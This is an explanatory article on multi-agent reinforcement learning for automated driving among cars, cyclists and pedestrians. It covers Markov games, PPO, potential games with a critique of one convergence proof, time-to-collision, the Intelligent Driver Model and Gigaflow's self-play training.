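# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for driving among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians

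## Driving among other road users as a learning problem

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for driving is the study of how to train automated vehicles by trial and error, in traffic where several road users learn or act strategically at once, so that the resulting vehicles do not hit people. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. The field adds other agents because roads are shared. It adds safety methods (penalties, hard limits, and shields, which are components that block dangerous actions) because trial and error alone does not guarantee that a vehicle will avoid dangerous mistakes. Training takes place mostly in simulators because, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out, learning to drive this way needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect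 on real roads. Its research group hopes eventually to run the system in Tartu, Estonia.

A car is about to turn right across a cycle lane. A cyclist is coming up behind it in the lane, and a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb of the side street. The car can go now, stop and let both pass, or creep forward and see what they do.

The state of this scene is everything that affects what happens next, including positions, speeds, the traffic light and whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The observation is the part of the state that the car receives, which leaves out the pedestrian's intentions and anyone behind a parked van. An action is a choice of acceleration and steering for the next fraction of a second. The reward is a number the car receives after each action, perhaps a small positive amount for progress and a large negative amount for a collision. A policy is the rule, usually a neural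 network, that maps observations to actions. The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose policy is being trained or tested.

Since a bad decision now may cause a crash only later, the policy must maximise a sum of rewards over time. Rewards further in the future normally count for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), a driving system, uses γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so a collision one second away keeps 90% of its weight, one five seconds away keeps 61%, and one thirty seconds away keeps about 5%. The policy therefore gives ample weight to the consequences of turning across a cycle lane, but very little to the later benefits of choosing a quieter route.

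The driving policy sits between sensing and control. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) separates the policy from sensing, which builds a model of where the objects, kerbs, signs and drivable paths are. A controller then turns the policy's chosen motion into steering angle, throttle and brake. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes this division into perception, planning and control as the older approach, and contrasts it with end-to-end driving, where one network turns sensor data directly into commands. Multi-agent training mostly deals with the planning stage. Its fast simulators give the policy a list of objects such as vehicles and lanes instead of camera images, and the list includes even cyclists whom a real camera would have missed. A collision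 rate from such a simulator therefore measures the policy's decisions assuming accurate perception. *Pictura* (2026) comes somewhat closer to camera input by drawing cars, cyclists and pedestrians as shaded boxes from the driver's viewpoint.

### Other people as part of the environment

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

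In this model, the cyclist and the pedestrian are part of the transition function. For example, if the car creeps forward, the pedestrian might stay put with probability 0.7 and step out with probability 0.3. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this way of modelling other agents means they "can only be part of the environment" and so have fixed behaviour.

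A fixed transition function can include road users who react to the car, such as a pedestrian who steps back whenever a car creeps forward. It is harder to capture behaviour that depends on something missing from the current state, such as whether the pedestrian glanced at the car two seconds ago. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the car's own motion is Markovian but argue that the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists need not be. Memory helps with this problem. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) notes that when agents see only part of the scene, policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

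Memory does not help when other road users change how they react. Suppose the cyclist is learning too. The car learns that creeping forward makes cyclists brake, so it creeps more. The cyclist then learns that creeping cars usually stop, and quits braking. The car's data on the effects of creeping are now out of date. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how it can trap each agent in an endless cycle of adapting to the others. A milder version of the problem applies to human road users, even though they do not retrain between simulator runs. Data on how people respond to cautious cars may be a poor guide to how they respond to assertive ones.

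A policy can fail badly when the other agents change. In an old experiment, Littman used an ordinary single-agent method to train a player for a simple football game on a four-by-five grid, against an opponent that moved at random. The player won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-written one, and none against one trained specifically to beat it. Cyclists are not trying to defeat other road users, so the last result is a worst case that traffic should not reproduce. The 26.1% is more worrying because the hand-written player followed simple fixed rules and had not adapted to its opponent. As a remedy, Littman proposed the Markov game, in which every agent has its own actions and its own reward.

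### How a policy improves

Most current driving research trains its policies with a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected reward.

1. The current policy drives in many simulated scenes at once, and the program records each observation, action and reward.
2. A second network, the critic, predicts how much discounted reward usually follows from a given situation. The amount that actually followed, minus this prediction, is the action's advantage. If the critic expected 4.0 at the cycle lane and waiting brought 4.6, then waiting has an advantage of +0.6.
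3. The program changes the policy's weights a little, so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so.
4. It discards the recordings, which describe a policy that no longer exists, and starts again.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) writes the third step as

θ ← θ + α · average of [ A(o, a) · ∇ log π(a | o) ]

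where θ stands for the network's weights, α for the step size, A(o, a) for the advantage of action a given observation o, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy picks a. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. In the basic version the total reward of the whole drive takes the place of A. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed that this version does not need the Markov assumption at all, which is a real attraction where pedestrians are concerned, although the advantage is harder to estimate without it.

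Collecting experience is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same batch of recordings. This often wrecks the policy, because the weights run far away from the ones that produced the data. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the usual fix. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximise the average of

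min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

with ε typically 0.2. Say the old policy waited for the cyclist with probability 0.20 and waiting turned out well. Raising that probability to 0.24 improves the objective; raising it further on the same data earns nothing more. For an action that turned out badly, the credit for making it rarer stops at 80% of its old probability. Clipping does not forbid larger changes, it just removes the reason to make them. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. (A single task with a dreadful score dragged the second figure below zero.) *TerraTransfer++* still clips at 0.2, nine years later.

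PPO maximises average total reward. Collisions reduce that average only by their penalty multiplied by how often they happen, so a policy that causes some collisions will score higher than a safer one if it earns enough extra reward elsewhere.

### One network, many road users

A simulated junction may hold thirty road users. Training a separate network for each is possible but wasteful. The common alternative is parameter sharing, in which one network controls all the agents, computing each agent's action from that agent's own observation. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how two driving simulators, Gigaflow and GPUDrive, combine parameter sharing with hundreds to thousands of scenarios running in parallel. Every car's experience goes into the same update. Because the policy is then trained mostly among copies of itself, this is also a form of self-play.

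Parameter sharing can cause problems when the agents differ. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, found that it cuts training time but can harm learning when applied indiscriminately, and that the outcome depends heavily on the environment. They therefore grouped agents by ability and goal and shared parameters within each group. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead proves that one network can control different kinds of agents if its input indicates which agent it is controlling. Traffic is a clear case of unlike agents, since a pedestrian can stop dead or turn on the spot and a car cannot. However, labelling the agents in the input is of limited use if the simulator moves them all in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians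 and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars, and instead gives each type its own dynamics, rewards and goals.

A simulator also contains information that no road user has, and centralised training with decentralised execution uses it to improve training. To estimate how good it was to start the turn, the critic can use the full state and everyone's actions, including those of the pedestrian behind the van. The policy's input includes the van but not the pedestrian. After training, the critic is no longer needed, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and each agent acts only on its own observation.

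The central controller is impractical partly because twenty cars with ten possible actions each have 10²⁰ joint actions, and partly because it cannot control pedestrians. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant arrangement in current research. It lists the need for central infrastructure during training as a drawback, though a simulator already provides that infrastructure. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have formally defined this arrangement, and counts parameter sharing as one form of it. He also thinks it fits most naturally where all agents share a single reward, as in a coordinated fleet. A driver and a cyclist who both want to go first do not share one.

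### Time-to-collision and the Intelligent Driver Model

Collisions are rare, so researchers also count near misses. The usual measure is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if both carried on as predicted. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972. When one road user follows another, time-to-collision equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car doing 10 m/s, 15 m behind a cyclist doing 5 m/s, has a time-to-collision of 15 / (10 − 5) = 3 seconds. If the cyclist slows to 2 m/s when the gap is down to 6 m, the time-to-collision falls to 6 / (10 − 2) = 0.75 seconds. *AgentDrive* (2026) would count that as a near miss, since its limits are 1.0 second for near misses and 0.5 for unsafe events. Gamerdinger and colleagues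 use a threshold of 3 seconds, so near-miss counts from different papers are rarely comparable.

The more serious weakness of time-to-collision is that it depends on predicted motion. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it relative to an assumed motion model and treats it as infinite if the predicted paths never meet. For a pedestrian standing at the kerb, it is therefore infinite until they step off. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the measure on simulated crash scenarios and found that 99% of the pedestrians it flagged were labelled critical, but that it flagged only 3% of all the pedestrians labelled critical. Their labels are deliberately cautious and count anyone who could reach the car's path by walking in any direction, so a less strict standard would give a higher figure than 3%. Even so, a policy with a good time-to-collision record may have passed very close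 to pedestrians.

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is the formula that many simulators use to drive the other cars. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, designed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration to

a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (D / s)² ], with D = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, Δv the closing speed, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. D is the gap the driver wants, which is a minimum spacing s₀, plus the distance the car travels in T seconds, plus extra room when it is closing in on the vehicle ahead. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) lists typical values of 0.73 m/s² for a, 1.67 m/s² for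 b, 120 km/h for v₀, 1.6 seconds for T and 2 m for s₀. With these values, the desired gap in the 15 m example above is about 41 m, and the car brakes at about 4.6 m/s², nearly three times the comfortable rate.

IDM cars are designed not to hit the vehicle ahead, but Albeaik and colleagues prove that a stationary car closer than s₀ to the one in front will start to reverse, and that in some cases its computed speed diverges to minus infinity. Such starting positions can arise after lane changes and at on-ramps, and common simulators clip the bad values. The larger problem for safety testing is that the formula has no term for a cyclist alongside or a pedestrian at the kerb, and does not model distracted drivers.

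### Three settings

Papers on multi-agent driving often mix three settings, and a low collision count means something different in each.

In a connected fleet, the cars exchange messages and pursue a common goal. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) surveys work on such fleets, from shared perception to joint decisions. At the cycle lane, an oncoming car could report the pedestrian whom the turning car cannot see. Results from this work support claims about equipped vehicles while the radio link is working, but very few claims about the cyclist, who has no transmitter and has not agreed to pursue the common goal.

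The setting that matters for public roads today is one automated car among people, so a simulation needs stand-ins for those people. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a single ego vehicle among a mixture of cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and log replay, in which other road users repeat recorded movements. A replayed pedestrian walks on exactly as recorded even if the ego vehicle creeps forward. A good score in such traffic supports a claim about real streets only to the extent that the stand-ins behave like real people, and they do not behave much like real people in the moments of negotiation that make a turn hard.

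In fully simulated traffic, where every agent is trained, the agents do react to one another. Gigaflow reported the most striking result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. This is evidence only that the policy is safe among copies of itself. The Tartu group, which built a similar system, did not match that performance and still treats real deployment as a long-term goal. Training the surrounding cars also does not necessarily produce a better driver. When *DriveZero* let the ego vehicle's policy also control up to ten other cars, average scores on six tests were about the same as those of the single trained car, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

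Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two cars meeting at a junction without signals. If one is selfish and the other considerate, both get through. Two considerate cars wait for each other indefinitely, and two selfish ones crash. Whether the selfish policy is safe therefore depends on the other car's policy.

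## Traffic as a Markov game

The Markov game that Littman proposed builds this dependence on other road users into the model. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set one up for traffic from these parts:

- a state s, which combines the positions, speeds and headings of all N agents
- an action aᵢ for each agent i; together these form the joint action a
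- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which depend on everyone's actions
- a separate reward rᵢ(s, a) for each agent, which may also depend on everyone's actions
- a discount factor γ and a distribution of starting states.

All agents act at the same moment, each following its own policy πᵢ. Agent i's expected total reward is

Jᵢ(π₁, …, π_N) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Every policy appears on the left-hand side, so there is no best policy for the car until someone specifies what the cyclist does. The usual way out is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. In symbols, with π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i,

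Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

Guo and Zhang (2023), in *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games*, distinguish equilibria that hold from one given starting state from those that hold from every starting state. A driving policy needs the stronger kind, since a car can reach a junction with traffic in any arrangement. Neither kind guarantees safety, because an equilibrium is stable only with respect to the rewards. If the rewards penalize collisions too lightly, a stable set of policies can include collisions.

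### A merge with two equilibria

A car on a ramp and a car on the main road reach the merge point at the same time. Each car gets a reward of 2 for going first, 1 for going second, 0 if both wait and −10 if they crash. The ramp car's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Main-road car goes | Main-road car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Ramp car yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

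It is an equilibrium for the ramp car to go and the main-road car to yield. If the ramp car switched to yielding, its payoff would drop from 2 to 0, and if the main-road car switched to going, its payoff would drop from 1 to −10. The reverse, where the main-road car goes and the ramp car yields, is an equilibrium for the same reason.

In a third equilibrium, each car independently goes with probability 2/13. Going and yielding then earn the same on average, so neither car gains by changing its strategy. The cars crash in 2.4% of merges and end up in a standoff in 72%.

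Even the two good equilibria can cause trouble, because each works only if both cars follow it. Suppose one pair of cars learns that the ramp goes first, and another pair, trained separately, learns the opposite. If the ramp car from the first pair meets the main-road car from the second, both go. An automated car merging among people faces much the same problem, because the people have their own conventions and did not train with it.

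### Why equilibria are hard to learn

The natural method is gradient play, in which all agents run a policy-gradient method at once, each on its own reward:

θᵢ ← Proj[ θᵢ + η · ∇Jᵢ(θ) ]

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters of agent i's policy, η is the step size, and Proj moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The gradient is taken with respect to θᵢ alone.

A single learner that follows the gradient of its expected return eventually settles. With several learners, each has its own return to maximize, and non-stationarity means that this objective keeps changing as the others learn. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) identifies the main difficulty as follows: the agents' combined gradients need not be the gradient of any single function, so the learners can cycle. Large steps make matters worse. If both cars in the merge start out yielding and each switches to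 its best response, both go. On the next round both yield, then both go again.

Small steps prevent that cycle, but some games have no stable pair of deterministic policies. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) gives an example with two agents and two states. Agent A earns 2 per step in one state and agent B earns 2 per step in the other, whatever they do. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state flips if their choices differ. Whichever agent prefers the other state can always switch to it by changing its choice, so no pair of deterministic policies is stable. The conflict comes entirely from how the agents' actions change the state, not from the immediate rewards.

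In most traffic, the agents' rewards are neither identical nor opposed, because drivers want different things but all want to avoid a crash. Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that no algorithm was yet guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in games of this kind.

### Potential games

Yan and Liu's answer is to design the rewards so that a single landscape does exist. A Markov potential game has one function Φ of all the policies such that, whenever one agent changes its policy,

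Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The merge table has such a function. Let Φ be 0 if both cars yield, 2 if exactly one goes, and −9 if both go. When the main-road car switches from yielding to going while the ramp car goes, its reward falls from 1 to −10 and Φ falls from 2 to −9, a drop of 11 in both cases. The name "potential" comes from physics, where one can compute a potential as a line integral over a force field. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) computes a game's potential in the same way, using the gradients of the agents' rewards in place of the force field.

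In a potential game, agent i's gradient of Jᵢ equals its gradient of Φ, so agents that each follow their own gradient are together performing gradient ascent on Φ. At least one deterministic equilibrium exists, at the maximum of Φ, and gradient play converges to some equilibrium. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also proves that the number of steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, not their product. For nine cars with ten actions each, the sum is 90 and the product is a billion. The bound also grows with the number of joint states, which is 10¹⁸ if each of the nine cars can be in 100 situations. The equilibrium with random crashes is a saddle point of Φ, and gradient play drifts away from it.

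This does not establish which equilibrium the learners reach. A small two-player coordination game from the same paper has 13 strict equilibria, and the starting policies determine where a run ends up and how much reward the players get. In the merge, Φ equals 2 at both good equilibria, so it does not favor either.

To obtain a potential game, Yan and Liu build each agent's reward from two kinds of term:

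rᵢ = αᵢ · rᵢˢᵉˡᶠ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The own term covers whatever depends on agent i alone, such as keeping to a desired speed or a comfortable ride. The pair terms cover interactions, such as a penalty for getting close to agent j, and must be symmetric, so that rᵢⱼ = rⱼᵢ. Each agent's next state must also depend only on its own state and action, which is true of cars until they collide.

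The proposed potential is the sum of each car's own term and one term for each pair of cars. If car i changes its policy, its own term and the terms for its pairs change by the same amount in the potential as in its reward. The proof holds only if the remaining terms, which concern other cars, do not change.

Symmetric pair terms suit traffic because the distance between two road users is the same for both. Guo and Zhang use the same structure to model crowd movement, where each pedestrian may have different preferences about where to go and how fast.

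### Nine cars at a ramp

Yan and Liu test a forced merge in which one car on a ramp, the ego vehicle, must enter a single lane with four cars ahead of it and four behind. The experiments contain only cars, although the paper's opening also mentions bicycles and pedestrians as interacting agents. Each of the nine cars chooses its acceleration using the same shared network. The terms for individual cars penalise departures from 15 m/s and hard acceleration. The terms for pairs of cars penalise a short time-to-collision within a lane and, across lanes, nearly equal arrival times at the merge point. Training left out the tightest situations, since every starting position had gaps of at least 7 m and a time-to-collision of at least 4 seconds.

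For comparison, Yan and Liu trained a single ego vehicle with the same reward design among IDM cars. They then tested both policies in traffic run by the shared network ("equilibrium" traffic), in IDM traffic, and in traffic that holds a constant speed whatever happens, as a stand-in for distracted drivers. A further test used recordings from Interstate 80, a US freeway. The table gives averages, taken over five training runs for the simulated traffic. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as jolting.

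| Surrounding traffic | Ego vehicle | Collisions | Closest gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Multi-agent | 0 of 500 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | Single-agent | 0 of 500 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| IDM | Multi-agent | 0 of 500 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| IDM | Single-agent | 0 of 500 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Constant speed | Multi-agent | 15.4 of 500 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
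| Constant speed | Single-agent | 15.6 of 500 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Recorded | Multi-agent | 0 of 100 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Recorded | Single-agent | 3.6 of 100 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Recorded | Human driver | 0 of 100 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 2.6 |

Neither policy hit anything in equilibrium traffic or in Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic, though zero collisions in 500 scenarios is still consistent with a collision rate of a few per thousand. In IDM traffic, the multi-agent policy was much slower than the other policy and came slightly closer to other vehicles.

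Yan and Liu count the constant-speed result in favour of multi-agent training, but the difference between 15.4 and 15.6 collisions per run amounts to one collision over five runs, 77 against 78 in 2,500 trials. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, because a car that never brakes can run into whatever merges ahead of it. Still, multi-agent training gave essentially no extra protection against drivers who do not react. This is disappointing after Yan and Liu's 2025 paper, where three cars crossed a junction and the same comparison gave 1 collision in 500 against 11.

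The best evidence for the method comes from the recorded traffic, with no collisions compared with 3.6 in 100. However, this does not test negotiation, because the other road users only replay their logged movements. A driver who made room for a human merging there makes the same room for the ego vehicle.

 

The single-agent baseline also looks weak. In equilibrium traffic it accelerated or braked at 3.0 m/s² on average, compared with 0.5 m/s² for the multi-agent policy, even though both had the same penalty for hard acceleration. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each training run optimised its reward, and the multi-agent policy's shared network had nine cars' experience to learn from.

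### A driver who brakes

A more basic problem with the convergence guarantee is that its proof treats the other agents' trajectories as fixed when agent i changes its behaviour, on the grounds that each car's motion depends only on its own actions. But in the paper, each car's policy chooses those actions based on the joint state, and the network's inputs include the distance and relative speed of the cars directly ahead and behind. When the ramp car pulls in, the driver behind brakes, which changes that car's trajectory even though the driver's policy is the same.

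A simple test shows that this breaks the theorem. If agents change their policies one at a time until all have returned to their original policies, the gains each agent made from its own changes must sum to zero across all agents in a potential game, because Φ has returned to its starting value. *Gradient play in stochastic games* takes this test from the older theory of one-shot games and uses it to show that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not a Markov potential game.

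The same test works for a merge. Without the pair terms, each driver cares only about their own speed. The ramp driver can hold back or pull up to the line, and pulling up adds 4 to their reward. The main-road driver can ignore the ramp or brake whenever a car is at the line, and braking takes 9 from their reward. At the start, the ramp driver holds back and the main-road driver ignores the ramp.

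1. The main-road driver adopts the braking rule. Nobody is at the line, so the gain is 0.
2. The ramp driver pulls up and gains 4.
3. The main-road driver, who now has to brake, goes back to ignoring the ramp and gains 9.
4. The ramp driver holds back again and loses 4.

The total is 9, so the game has no potential function. Yet it meets all of Yan and Liu's stated conditions, with rewards that depend only on the driver's own speed and motion that depends only on the driver's own actions.

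*Gradient play in stochastic games* contains a restriction that repairs the proof: each agent must act on its own state alone, so its policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ). Other agents' trajectories are then unaffected. Guo and Zhang prove a continuous-time version. But a car that knows only its own position and speed cannot brake for a merging car or a child running into the road. It in effect follows a timetable, and it avoids collisions only if everyone's timetables are compatible and everyone keeps to them. A connected fleet with reserved slots at a junction might work like this, but one automated car among people could not. The car could react again if it drew up a new timetable from fresh observations every tenth of a second, but the theorem covers each timetable, not the driving that results from constantly replacing it.

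Some of the theory also applies when all agents have the same reward, because that reward is itself a potential, even when the agents react to one another. Guo and Zhang show that for one class of games with strongly coupled players, a potential exists only if the rewards are identical. One can also use an approximate potential. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a function that tracks each agent's gains to within some error α, and that maximising it gives an equilibrium up to that error. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of α. In the loop above, a discrepancy of 9 is spread over four steps, so α is at least 2.25, more than half of what the ramp driver gains by pulling up. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) describes newer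 work by Jordan and Kamgarpour on agents with partial observations, but that work assumes that both the agents' observations and their motion are decoupled.

Yan and Liu's training run still converged because their algorithm adjusts one shared network to increase the proposed potential directly. Gradient ascent on a single function tends to converge whether or not that function is the potential of any game. In effect, the nine cars trained as a team. When the ramp driver in the loop pulls up, that driver gains 4 but the team loses 5, so a team-trained ramp car would hold back. This behavior is sensible for a merging car and may explain the smooth driving in the table, but it does not show that the policies are a Nash equilibrium among self-interested drivers.

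### When the pedestrian has more to lose

The symmetry condition is also awkward for pedestrians, since a collision at 40 km/h may kill the pedestrian but only dent the car. Yan and Liu's 2025 theorem correctly used one common weight for all pairs. Their 2026 version appears to allow for unequal harm, but only because it drops this restriction and lets the weights βᵢⱼ be any real numbers.

Suppose the driver gives the shared closeness penalty a weight of 1 and the pedestrian gives it a weight of 10. If the driver's move increases the penalty by 0.5, the driver loses 0.5, but if the pedestrian's move does the same, the pedestrian loses 5. The potential includes this pair's penalty only once, with one weight, so it can match the driver's loss or the pedestrian's but not both. In the printed formula, the order in which the agents are numbered determines whose weight is used.

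With only two road users there is an easy repair. Leonardos and colleagues define weighted potential games, in which the change in Φ equals the agent's gain multiplied by a positive constant wᵢ, and show that policy gradient still converges. Here the driver's constant is 10 and the pedestrian's is 1, which gives

Φ = 10 · (driver's own term) + (pedestrian's own term) + 10 · (shared penalty)

In general the constants must satisfy wᵢβᵢⱼ = wⱼβⱼᵢ for every pair, and with three road users this can be impossible. Say the pedestrian weighs a collision with the car 20 times as heavily as the driver does, the cyclist weighs one 5 times as heavily as the driver does, and the pedestrian and cyclist weigh a collision with each other equally. The driver's constant must then be 20 times the pedestrian's and 5 times the cyclist's, while the pedestrian's and cyclist's constants must be equal. No such numbers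 exist. (All of this also assumes policies that read only the agent's own state.)

A designer could restore the symmetry by using the pedestrian's weight in the car's reward. This would also make the car more careful, which seems right. But the designer chooses only the car's reward, and real pedestrians differ in how much risk they accept. An equilibrium computed with the wrong reward for the pedestrian predicts the wrong behaviour.

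Having more to lose in a crash does not give the pedestrian priority either. If we replace the main-road car in the merge table with a pedestrian whose loss in a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, both deterministic equilibria remain, including the one in which the merging car goes first and the pedestrian waits.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, players choose in sequence rather than simultaneously. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and makes the best reply. The leader anticipates this reply, so it maximises J_L(π_L, BR(π_L)), where BR(π_L) is the follower's best reply. Training the two policies requires a bilevel algorithm, which solves the follower's problem inside the leader's.

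If the ramp car leads in the merge, it earns 2 by going, because the main-road car then yields, and 1 by yielding, because the main-road car then goes. The ramp car therefore goes, which selects one of the two equilibria. The model suits situations with a clear order, such as when one car is already at the merge point or when a priority rule gives the main road the lead. It helps less when two cars arrive together, because if each acts as the leader, both go.

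The leader also relies on the follower to notice its move. Suppose that, with probability q, the follower is not looking and goes regardless. The leader's expected reward is then 2(1 − q) − 10q, or 2 − 12q, for going and 1 for yielding, so it goes whenever q is below 1/12. A car trained on these rewards would go even if one driver in thirteen were not looking. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about one in a thousand. If the follower is a pedestrian at the kerb, their safety depends on the size of the penalty and on how accurately the car estimates the chance that they have not seen it.

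## Training many road users together by self-play

In Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, one network drives every road user in a crowded town, each with its own goal and reward. PPO trains this network on far more simulated driving than earlier projects used, and the training does not involve computing an equilibrium. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that the resulting policy beat specialist systems on three benchmarks without having seen any human driving.

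### One training cycle

Gigaflow runs 38,400 separate worlds on eight graphics processors (GPUs). At the start of an episode, it places between 1 and 150 agents at random positions on the road in each world and rejects any that overlap. The roads come from eight synthetic maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which Gigaflow stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. Agents are rectangles from 0.8 to 7 m long, so the smallest take up about as much room as a pedestrian. Each agent gets a destination and up to three waypoints.

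The program then draws each agent's reward weights. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point for everyone, but most penalties vary from agent to agent:

| Event | Reward | Range of the random weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at speed v (in m/s) | −(α + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | −α | 0 to 0.1 |

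An agent that draws a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for a crash at 10 m/s, the same amount it earns for reaching a waypoint, while an agent that draws 3 loses 4 points for the same crash. The training traffic therefore includes drivers with little reason to avoid a slow collision, and others with almost no direct reason to stop at a red light. A single network can produce all these driving styles because it receives the agent's own reward weights as part of its input, a method called reward conditioning. An operator can then choose a style by setting the weights, without retraining.

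Every 0.3 seconds, each agent chooses one of 12 actions, which combine four possible changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. All agents share one policy network with about 3 million parameters, and the critic is a nearly identical network with another 3 million. To imitate bad drivers, the simulator occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. It leaves these agents' experience out of the training data, but the agents around them still have to deal with their behavior.

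After 128 steps, or about 38 seconds of driving, the program calculates the advantage of every action. Most advantages are close to zero and would barely change the network. A car following its lane, for example, does about as well as the critic expected. Gigaflow discards every sample whose advantage is smaller than 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of the data and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried shorter runs without this filter, and those policies levelled off at a much lower score on one driving test and failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

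PPO makes three passes over the remaining samples, and then the next cycle begins. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a collision thirty seconds away keeps about 90% of its weight, compared with 5% in *TerraTransfer++*. This long horizon affects how the agents drive; when the researchers blocked a road 156 m ahead of a car, the car took another route.

### What agents cannot see about one another

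Each agent in Gigaflow observes the position, heading, velocity and size of up to 20 agents within 200 m, but not their acceleration, goals or reward weights. Gigaflow does not model blocked views, so a car in training can see a pedestrian behind a parked van unless 20 other agents are closer.

The merge from the previous section shows why the hidden weights matter. The ramp car benefits from going only if the main-road car is unlikely to go too. A ramp car that always trains with the same partner can learn that the partner always yields, and stop checking. In Gigaflow, the main-road car may have drawn a collision weight of 0 or 3, may be turning off before the merge, or may be unable to see the ramp car. These cases look the same from outside, so the ramp car does best with a policy that works well on average across all of them and adapts when the other car's speed reveals its intentions.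 A private convention such as "the ramp always goes first" would cause too many crashes to persist through training.

This robustness has limits. PPO maximises the average return, so a type of driver that appears once in 100,000 encounters has little influence on the policy. The network also has no memory, so its response to another car depends only on what that car is doing now, even if the car ran a red light ten seconds ago.

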